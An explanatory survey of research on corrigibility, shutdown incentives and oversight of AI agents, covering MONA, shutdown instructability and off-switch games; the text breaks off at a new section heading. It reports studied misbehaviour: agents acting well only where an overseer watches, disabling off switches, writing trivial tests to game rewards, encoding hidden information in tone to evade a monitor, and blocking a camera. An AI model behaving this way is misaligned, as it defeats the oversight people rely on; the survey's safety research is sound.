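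Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, so anything that affects the total reward influences which policies they keep. Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the action that actually happened. It may not converge, because its equations sometimes have no solution. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, learns from an action drawn from the agent's intended policy. It is on-policy but converges to the same result as Q-learning. The convergence proofs for Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning require the agent to visit every combination of state and action infinitely often, and no general rule for choosing actions guarantees this when something else can change the agent's actions.

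Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules on a task in which the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, and lands in the other one 10% of the time. In the simulation, it gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, those rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, an overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs of 10 million steps produced the same policy. The table's last column follows from the payoffs.

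| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scores higher by behaving well where the overseer looks and exploiting the reward's flaw elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because the overseer can see from their failures that the reward is faulty.

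Ignoring later changes in an agent's behaviour is harmful when the agent ought to foresee them. Two further tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, an agent could disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. After 100 million steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Virtual Sarsa's results were unstable, with individual runs switching between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this.

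A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by choosing how to record each event. If the training program records the drunken moves as part of the environment, Q-learning takes them into account and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. But if the overseer in the reporting example cuts the power instead of overriding the agent's second choice, the stop also counts as part of the environment. The best available action after a "worrying" report then earns 0, and Q-learning assigns a value of 6 to frankness and 8 to slanting. A Q-learning agent therefore ignores only the interruptions that its designers have set up as changes to its actions.

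### Planning for a changed objective

People may also correct an agent by changing its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that judge all future outcomes by their current reward function and distinguishes those that plan for a later change from those that ignore it.

Suppose an agent can collect ten objects a day for two days, and its current reward function counts rocks. Tonight its user will change the function to count diamonds, unless the agent gives up one rock today to avoid the user. An agent that plans for the change predicts that it would collect diamonds tomorrow, which its current function doesn't count. It expects a reward of 10 if it lets the user make the change and 19 if it avoids the user, so it avoids the user. An agent that ignores the change plans as though it will collect rocks on both days. It expects 19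 if it avoids the user and 20 if it doesn't, so it lets the change happen and collects diamonds tomorrow.

The agent that ignores the change prepares poorly for it. If it could give up two rocks today to build a cart that brings in five more rocks tomorrow, it would build the cart, which would be useless once diamonds counted instead. This mistake resembles the bad bets of an agent with causal indifference, which also plans for a future that people will prevent. An agent that planned for the change would not waste the two rocks, but it would have a reason to stop its user from changing its goal.

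### Short-horizon training and the outer loop

A more drastic method is to credit each action only with its immediate reward, which is the same as setting the discount γ to 0. In the reporting example, the agent then gets 0 for a frank report and −1 for a slanted one. The 10 for a continued run comes later, so it isn't counted, and the overseer's order no longer lies on a path from the report to anything the agent is trained to increase.

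An incentive to influence later consequences can return if a second process selects among the trained agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with population-based training, which they used in their recommender simulation. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learners' settings. Even if each learner looks only one step ahead, the outer loop compares learners at the end of an interval, after their earlier actions have affected their performance.

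Suppose a laboratory trains ten reporting agents on the report alone, but occasionally replaces the two that earned the least reward over complete runs with copies of higher-earning agents. An honest agent earns an average of 6 per run, and one that slants its reports earns 8. The replacement step therefore favours slanting agents, even though each agent's own training penalises slanting.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. They built very simple tests to tell the two apart. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25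 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gives a higher immediate reward than cooperating but a lower reward in the long run, so an agent that looks only one step ahead should always defect.

Ordinary learners passed these tests, but adding population-based training often made them fail. Q-learning also sometimes failed, so a designer cannot assume that a learner with a discount factor of zero is short-sighted. In the recommender simulation, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

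### Approval in place of later rewards

An agent that looks only one step ahead cannot learn from later rewards that a step was useful preparation. If writing a frank report costs the agent 0.5 in effort and a thin one costs nothing, short-horizon training favours the thin report. *MONA*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, supplies the missing foresight through a person or a model that judges each action in advance. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

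r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a),

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from all later steps instead. To train a neural network this way, the researchers let the agent act through a whole episode, cut the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and run the usual update as if every step were a complete episode.

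If an approver gives 2 to a frank report and 0 to a thin one, the frank report scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the agent writes it. The approver must judge whether the report looks useful before seeing how the run turns out. The researchers use the graphical criterion to show that the agent has a control incentive on the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the overseer's order, which comes later.

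The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used identical rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

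In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model could solve most of the problems before training, the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

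**Hiding information from a monitor.** The same model summarised a loan application while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer in 70% of cases and nationality predicted it in all of them. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it with hardly any penalty, because it described the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones and then read the answer from the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but did not affect the MONA agent's. The researchers once accidentally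 rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

**Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one. Training with MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training.

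These tests are small, and the language-model tasks had two steps each. The researchers published code for the grid world but could not share the details of the language-model training. Ordinary training did not always lead to cheating. In an auction game left out of the main results, pairs of ordinary agents found ways to collude but went back to competing, as the MONA agents did.

### Where the approval comes from

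The result depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers also tried an approver that passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's loan decision as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead. Decoupled approval also rewards an agent with something other than its own future rewards, but it would have the same weakness if the rating were based on what happens after the action.

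The safest approver predicts how much an action would help if the approver had to finish the task. This limits the agent to plans that the approver could carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, since people can evaluate plans they could not have devised. Delegating the prediction brings back some of the danger. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly expect a high reward, and bid up the approval without anyone objecting to how the agent would earn it. An approver who plays out the whole episode in the real environment and rewards the agent for the result is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

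Keeping outcomes out of the approval limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because no human approver would have seen its value in advance. How much performance is lost depends on the approver. The researchers prove that the method finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true value of each action's consequences under optimal play, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals their value under the expert's play. In the camera task, adding noise to the approval made the agent less reliable. A designer can compensate by extending the training horizon by a few steps, and some intermediate horizons gave good performance without cheating. However, the safe horizon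 depends on how many steps the cheating takes, which designers will not usually know. The researchers wrote in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for future systems whose strategies people cannot follow.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Misleading the approver also takes one step. Suppose a polished but slanted report takes 1 off the agent's score but convinces the approver to add 4. The total is 3, compared with 1.5 for the frank report, so the agent writes the slanted one. It still has no control incentive on the overseer's order. But if the approver is also the overseer, the same false belief will lead them to let a faulty run continue.

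The method also removes only the reward for long-range plans, and an agent may pursue such plans for other reasons. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time but still write coherent paragraphs. If earlier training has given a model lasting goals, it may carry out a multi-step plan that its short-horizon training never rewarded.

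## What human control requires beyond a missing incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence its overseer can still leave the overseer badly informed, for example by writing thin reports. Carey and Everitt therefore define the result a designer wants, *shutdown instructability*, as three conditions on the agent's behaviour and its effects. They prove that an agent that meets all three will, on average, benefit the human or at least do no harm. Because the conditions concern behaviour rather than motives, a designer can test for them without inspecting the agent's internals or assuming that it maximises anything.

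### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the shutdown problem, H = 0 is an order to stop, S = 0 means that the agent and its subagents have really shut down, and U is the human's utility. Write pa<sup>H</sup> for what the human observes before giving the order, and U<sub>S=0</sub> for the utility the human would get if everything shut down. A policy π is shutdown instructable if it satisfies

- obedience: P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
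- vigilance: with probability 1, H = 0 whenever E<sup>π</sup>[U | pa<sup>H</sup>] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | pa<sup>H</sup>]
- caution: E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0

Obedience means that the agent always shuts down for real when ordered to stop, along with any helpers. The order is set by intervention, so the condition covers even orders the human would never give. Carey and Everitt call a policy *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the orders the human actually gives.

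The agent's policy must ensure that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human orders a stop whenever, given what they have observed, letting the agent proceed would be worse on average than shutting it down. They may also order stops that aren't needed.

Caution means that shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected value of at least 0, the value of a neutral outcome. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the reporting agent is frank and obeys every order, but first dismantles the system it replaced, so that stopping a run is worth −18 to the human. The overseer still does best to stop the faulty runs, which would be worth −20 if they continued, and the human's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 18 = −1.2. If stopping were worth −25, a vigilant overseer could let even the faulty runs continue.

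Carey and Everitt compare two policies for the chatbot whose manipulation reverses its user's instruction. Under *respect-obey*, it follows the instruction without manipulating the user. Under *manipulate-invert*, it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says. The two reversals in manipulate-invert cancel out, so under both policies the conversation continues exactly when the user values it, and the user's expected utility is 1/2. Only respect-obey is shutdown instructable, because manipulate-invert disobeys the user's instruction.

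### What the guarantee is worth

The proof that a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, meaning that E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ 0, divides the human's possible observations into two groups. After some observations, letting the agent proceed would be worse than shutdown. A vigilant human then orders a stop and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets exactly what shutdown would give. After all other observations, what the agent does is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over both groups gives

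E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second is caution.

This is a low standard, as the thin report shows. With a thin report, the overseer lets 85% of runs continue, including the 60% that are sound and another 25% that are faulty. The agent obeys every order, and a stopped run loses the human nothing, so obedience and caution hold. If a faulty run loses the human 20, an allowed run is worth (0.6 × 10 − 0.25 × 20)/0.85, or about 1.2, on average. Letting it continue is the right decision on the information available, so the overseer is vigilant. All three conditions hold, yet the human expects only 1 per run overall, compared with 6 from a frank report.

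If a faulty run causes a loss of 30, the same allowed run is worth about −1.8. An overseer who lets it continue is no longer vigilant, and the human's expected value is −1.5. The table compares four kinds of report. In the first three rows, the overseer allows every run that looks clear.

| Report | Human expects if a fault costs 20 | Vigilant? | Human expects if a fault costs 30 | Vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
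| Frank | 6 | yes | 6 | yes |
| Thin | 1 | yes | −1.5 | no |
| Slanted | 0 | yes | −3 | no |
| None, and the overseer stops every run | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |

Even the original slanting agent meets the conditions when the penalty for a fault is 20, because a run that continues after the agent reports "clear" then has the same value as a stopped run.

Whether a human is vigilant therefore depends on the information they have. Carey and Everitt note that a human who knows nothing can be vigilant by ordering a stop every time, and that more information about the agent's plans lets the human be vigilant with fewer stops. But an agent that withholds information violates the condition only if the overseer then allows something worse than shutdown. The thin report leaves out information and prevents a stop in a quarter of all runs, which makes it a counterexample to Carey and Everitt's claim that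 a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown.

The definition also uses the true expectation under the agent's actual policy, not the overseer's estimate. A conscientious overseer can therefore fail to be vigilant if they don't realise how much thin reports leave out. This is why Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular human, since the same agent may meet the conditions with one overseer but not another.

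They acknowledge that some manipulation remains possible. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no need to stop it as long as the benefit outweighed the harm.

### Shutting down without an order

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore consider an agent that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if, for every observation the human might make,

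E<sup>π</sup>[U | pa<sup>H</sup>] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | pa<sup>H</sup>] implies P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | pa<sup>H</sup>) = 1.

Shutdown alignment does not require an agent to follow the overseer's orders. If the reporting agent could inspect its own runs and stopped the faulty ones itself, ignoring the overseer, the human would expect 6, as with frank reporting, and the agent would be shutdown aligned. The chatbot that follows manipulate-invert is also shutdown aligned, because it works out what each user wants despite having manipulated them.

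Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial by almost the same proof. Carey and Everitt also show that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must be weakly shutdown instructable if it does not shut down every time, can reliably shut itself down, and is uncertain enough about the human's values. Such an agent cannot rule out that shutdown is better, so it has to rely on a vigilant human to tell it.

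### When the human changes their mind

The self-inspecting agent gives the human 6 only as long as it knows what the human wants. Suppose circumstances change so that even a sound run is worth −5 to the human. The overseer orders every run to stop, but the agent still stops only the faulty ones. The human now expects 0.6 × (−5) = −3, compared with 0 if the agent stopped every run.

This agent lacks what the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called *non-obstruction*. An agent is non-obstructive over a range of possible human goals if, for every goal in that range, a human with that goal does at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason to want corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

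Carey and Everitt turn both suggestions into a theorem. They represent a change of mind by two interventions, one replacing the human's utility function and the other replacing the function that determines the human's orders. A change is *vigilance preserving* if the human remains vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

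Obedience and vigilance are enough. Suppose the human's goals change but the human stays vigilant. The agent is still obedient, because obedience concerns what happens when someone sets the order to "stop" and does not depend on what the human wants or when they would give that order. The first part of the earlier proof therefore applies to the new goals.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any lapse and construct a change of mind that makes it harmful. If the agent would disobey in some situation, they imagine a human who orders it to stop there and suffers an enormous loss when it continues. If the human fails to be vigilant after some observation, they imagine that letting the agent run then is enormously harmful. In both cases, the human would have been better off if the agent had shut down.

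The conditions require certainty because the theorem covers humans who might lose any amount if the agent disobeys. An agent that disobeys once in a million times is fine for a human who loses little by it, but not for one who loses enough. The theorem does not involve caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still have made switching it off harmful to the human.

Shutdown alignment lacks this protection. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot user who comes to want only to be obeyed. The manipulate-invert chatbot does the opposite of everything the user says, so the user would be better off if it shut down.

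### What an indifferent agent would also need

Carey and Everitt use these definitions to work out which assumptions utility indifference and causal indifference require to keep a human in control.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The human | every policy that is best for the task, given permission to continue, leaves the human vigilant | every policy the method would choose leaves the human vigilant |
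| Ability to obey | whatever the agent did at D1, it can still obey at D2 | at least one policy is obedient |
| Harm from shutdown | shutdown is harmless under every policy | shutdown is harmless under the policies the method would choose |
| Orders | both orders always have some chance of occurring | no condition |
| Result, if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough | weakly shutdown instructable | shutdown instructable |

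Causal indifference needs less because the agent plans for an order to stop and so avoids helpers that would ignore it. Neither method ensures vigilance. An agent with either kind of indifference still picks the thin report, so the assumption in the first row fails when a faulty run costs 30 and the overseer allows the runs that look clear.

### Making the conditions part of the objective

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes the conditions directly. The agent chooses the policy that maximises its expected reward, E<sup>π</sup>[R], among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition.

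Without the constraints, the agent that receives 10 for a continued run would write the thin report. If the human loses 30 from a faulty run and the overseer allows every run that looks clear, the vigilance constraint excludes the thin report, so the agent reports frankly. If the human loses only 20, the constraint permits the thin report and the agent chooses it. The result changes at a loss of 24, where a run that looks clear in a thin report is worth no more than a stopped one.

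To apply the constraint, the designer must know whether a fault costs more or less than 24. If they believe it costs 20 when it really costs 30, the algorithm permits the thin report and the human's expected utility is −1.5. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to protect against errors in the utility function, so a method that requires the correct function as an input defeats that purpose.

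Carey and Everitt reply that designers can come close to meeting the conditions without fully knowing the human's values. To keep the human vigilant, designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, have AI advisers debate those plans in front of the overseer, use indifference methods to remove the agent's reasons to lie, and use tools that examine its internals to look for lies. To make the agent cautious, they could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. The definitions would set a target for these methods, though Carey and Everitt expect some of them to fall short because the target requires vigilance with probability 1. This is a reasonable research programme, but the proof applies only to an algorithm that nobody can yet run, not to the methods available now.

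Obedience does not depend on human values, but the agent must understand what counts as shutting down. Someone can shut down a simple machine by pulling the plug. But cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off a system that has passed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that a proper shutdown should end the agent's influence on the world and return control responsibly to people.

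### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

A different approach keeps the causal path through the overseer's decision and tries to make the agent value that decision. In an *assistance game* (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), the agent aims to maximise the human's utility, which only the human knows. The agent has to learn it from what the human does, which may include trying to switch the agent off.

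Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would give the human a utility of U<sub>a</sub>. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U<sub>a</sub>. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it, yielding U<sub>a</sub>, or switches the robot off, yielding 0. If π(U<sub>a</sub>) is the probability that the human allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

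Δ = E[π(U<sub>a</sub>) U<sub>a</sub>] − max{E[U<sub>a</sub>], 0}.

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative. A rational human allows the action exactly when U<sub>a</sub> is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for such a human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

For example, suppose the robot believes that an action will give the human a payoff of 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational human would allow the action only if it is good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks. In the diagrams' terms, the robot has a benign control incentive on that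 decision, like an agent whose reward is the human's payoff.

The robot's deference depends on how well the human decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, with the formula

π(U<sub>a</sub>) = 1/(1 + exp(−U<sub>a</sub>/β)).

A β of 0 means perfect rationality, and as β grows the human's choices approach coin tosses.

| Human | Allows the good action | Allows the bad action | Value of waiting | The robot |
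|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (β = 0) | 100% | 0% | 8 | waits |
| β = 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 | waits |
| β = 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 | acts at once |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 | acts at once |

A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking a human first, so it is willing to wait only if the human is sure to agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

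When the robot's belief about U<sub>a</sub> follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U<sub>a</sub>)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U<sub>a</sub> rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose choices follow the stakes. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might.

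More uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to wait, but designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot serving customers with varying preferences produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Adding more reduced that value, especially when the robot had many actions to choose from. In the model, the human is also the robot's only source of information. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

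Later versions change how the human's choices reveal their preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utilities. The robot again never bypasses a fully rational human. It defers to a less rational one only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what the robot can learn, even from a human who never makes a mistake. Suppose one goal makes a single action best, while another makes that action and one alternative tie for best. If the two goals start out equally likely and the human picks at random among the best actions, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only to 2/3.

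### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the game to a series of orders. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far, then decides whether to obey. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With any other human, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and as its estimate improves, it comes to follow only the optimal orders.

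This disobedience benefits the human if the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and that blind obedience can then be better for the human. A robot whose model includes irrelevant extra features errs towards obedience.

In the simplest example, a robot chooses among three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The robot assumes that the human values a weighted sum of the features. The middle action is never the single best one, whatever the weights, so a robot that follows its own estimate never obeys an order to take it. If the middle action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every order to shut down, because its model includes no reason for the human to give one.

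Milli and colleagues suggest using this kind of refusal as a warning. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard method, should follow the human's first order almost every time. If it finds that it would disobey that order, it can conclude that its model is missing something and switch to obedience.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small error can defeat the approach. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and learns from the human, but it prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing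 it learns changes its choice. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. The other games are worth at most 2 each, too little to offset that loss, so the human's expected utility is negative whatever orders they give.

Adding an order to shut down makes no difference, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about θ. Building the robot so that it always carries out that order does help. The human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. The human's utility is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, which averages 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the order can't reach it, it does so, and the human's expected utility is negative again. Compensating the robot for shutdown, as utility indifference does, works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's utility but fails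 if the detour slightly raises it.

The theorems about deference do not cover this robot, because they apply only when the robot's beliefs about human preferences may be uncertain but are not mistaken. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for cases where other assurances have failed. He would rather rely on one small, verified module than on all of the robot's beliefs about human values being correct.

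Carey and Everitt add a case in which the robot is wrong about the operator's behaviour. The operator wants one of three actions. If the robot leaves the operator alone and follows the request, the operator gets 2/3. Manipulating the operator would distort the request in one of two ways, and the robot can undo whichever distortion it expects. The operator then gets slightly more than 2/3 if the robot guesses the distortion correctly, and −2/3 if it guesses wrongly.

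### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption but keeps the others: the robot and the human have the same payoff, the human is rational, consulting the human doesn't reduce the payoff, and the game lasts one round.

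In one example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is an older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

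If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run older code without asking and ask only about newer code, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, for the human's benefit.

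If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had written, the human would approve only the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows. Frank reporting therefore helps the overseer choose well and also removes this reason for a well-meaning agent to act without permission.

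Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best possible result is 1, and the assistant reaches it by always asking. If the human sees the full number, the best result rises to 4/3, but the assistant reaches it by running one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send more messages can also make it ask less often, as long as it still can't convey everything it knows.

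Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. Giving this human more information can lower the expected payoff, so an assistant that shares the human's goals could have a reason to keep the human less informed. This benefits the human according to the model's payoffs, but the researchers warn that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about. In that case, an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs could be concerning.

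### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds repeated interaction and a penalty for supervision. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that controls when the agent consults a human. At each step, the AI chooses *play* or *ask* while the human chooses *trust* or *oversee*. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can correct or stop the agent's proposed action. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no way to override an AI that chooses to play, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

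Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI can't gain independence at the human's expense. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared quantity Φ and a private term that the player's own policy cannot affect:

V<sup>AI</sup> = Φ(π<sup>AI</sup>, π<sup>H</sup>) + U<sup>AI</sup>(π<sup>H</sup>)

V<sup>H</sup> = Φ(π<sup>AI</sup>, π<sup>H</sup>) + U<sup>H</sup>(π<sup>AI</sup>).

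A further condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's private term does not fall when the AI plays instead of asking. Suppose the AI gains by switching from ask to play in some state. The AI's private term depends only on the human's policy, so the whole gain must come from Φ. The human's value includes the same rise in Φ, and by assumption the human's private term does not fall, so the human is no worse off.

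These conditions exclude the agents that cause the most concern. Suppose the original reporting agent could either ask about a faulty run, in which case the overseer would stop it, or play, in which case the run would continue. Playing raises the agent's reward from 0 to 10 and lowers the human's payoff from 0 to −20. If Φ rose by 10, the human's private term would have to fall by 30, which violates the ask-burden assumption. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result without this assumption. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, an AI that gains more than 2δ by playing also benefits the human. For the reporting agent, δ would be at least 30, so its gain of 10 is too small for the result to apply.

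Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the conclusion then follows immediately. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and deducts a small amount for asking and for overseeing. They prove that if a completely safe pair of policies exists, one such pair has the smallest total deduction for asking and overseeing of all safe pairs, and neither player can reduce it by changing only their own policy without giving up safety.

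The researchers tested this reward in a grid world, where they put lava in three places along a route the agent had already learned. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After 2,500 rounds of training, the agent reached the goal without entering lava. The agent asked and the human oversaw in about 28% of steps.

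A second test used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange with no details about what to buy or how much. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of the AI and the human. Over ten training runs, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

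No person took part in either test, and Overman and Bayati leave trials with real overseers to future work. They also decided in advance which steps were risky and how severe each harm would be, so the reward already contained the judgements that an overseer would otherwise make. The AI could not alter the description of each situation that the simulated human received. If the AI wrote those descriptions itself, it could make a risky step look safe, and the human would choose to trust it.

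## Whether the diagrams describe trained AI agents

The results so far concern agents in diagrams. A designer who applies them to a trained system also assumes that

- the graph contains every arrow that matters
- the agent comes close to the best policy available to it
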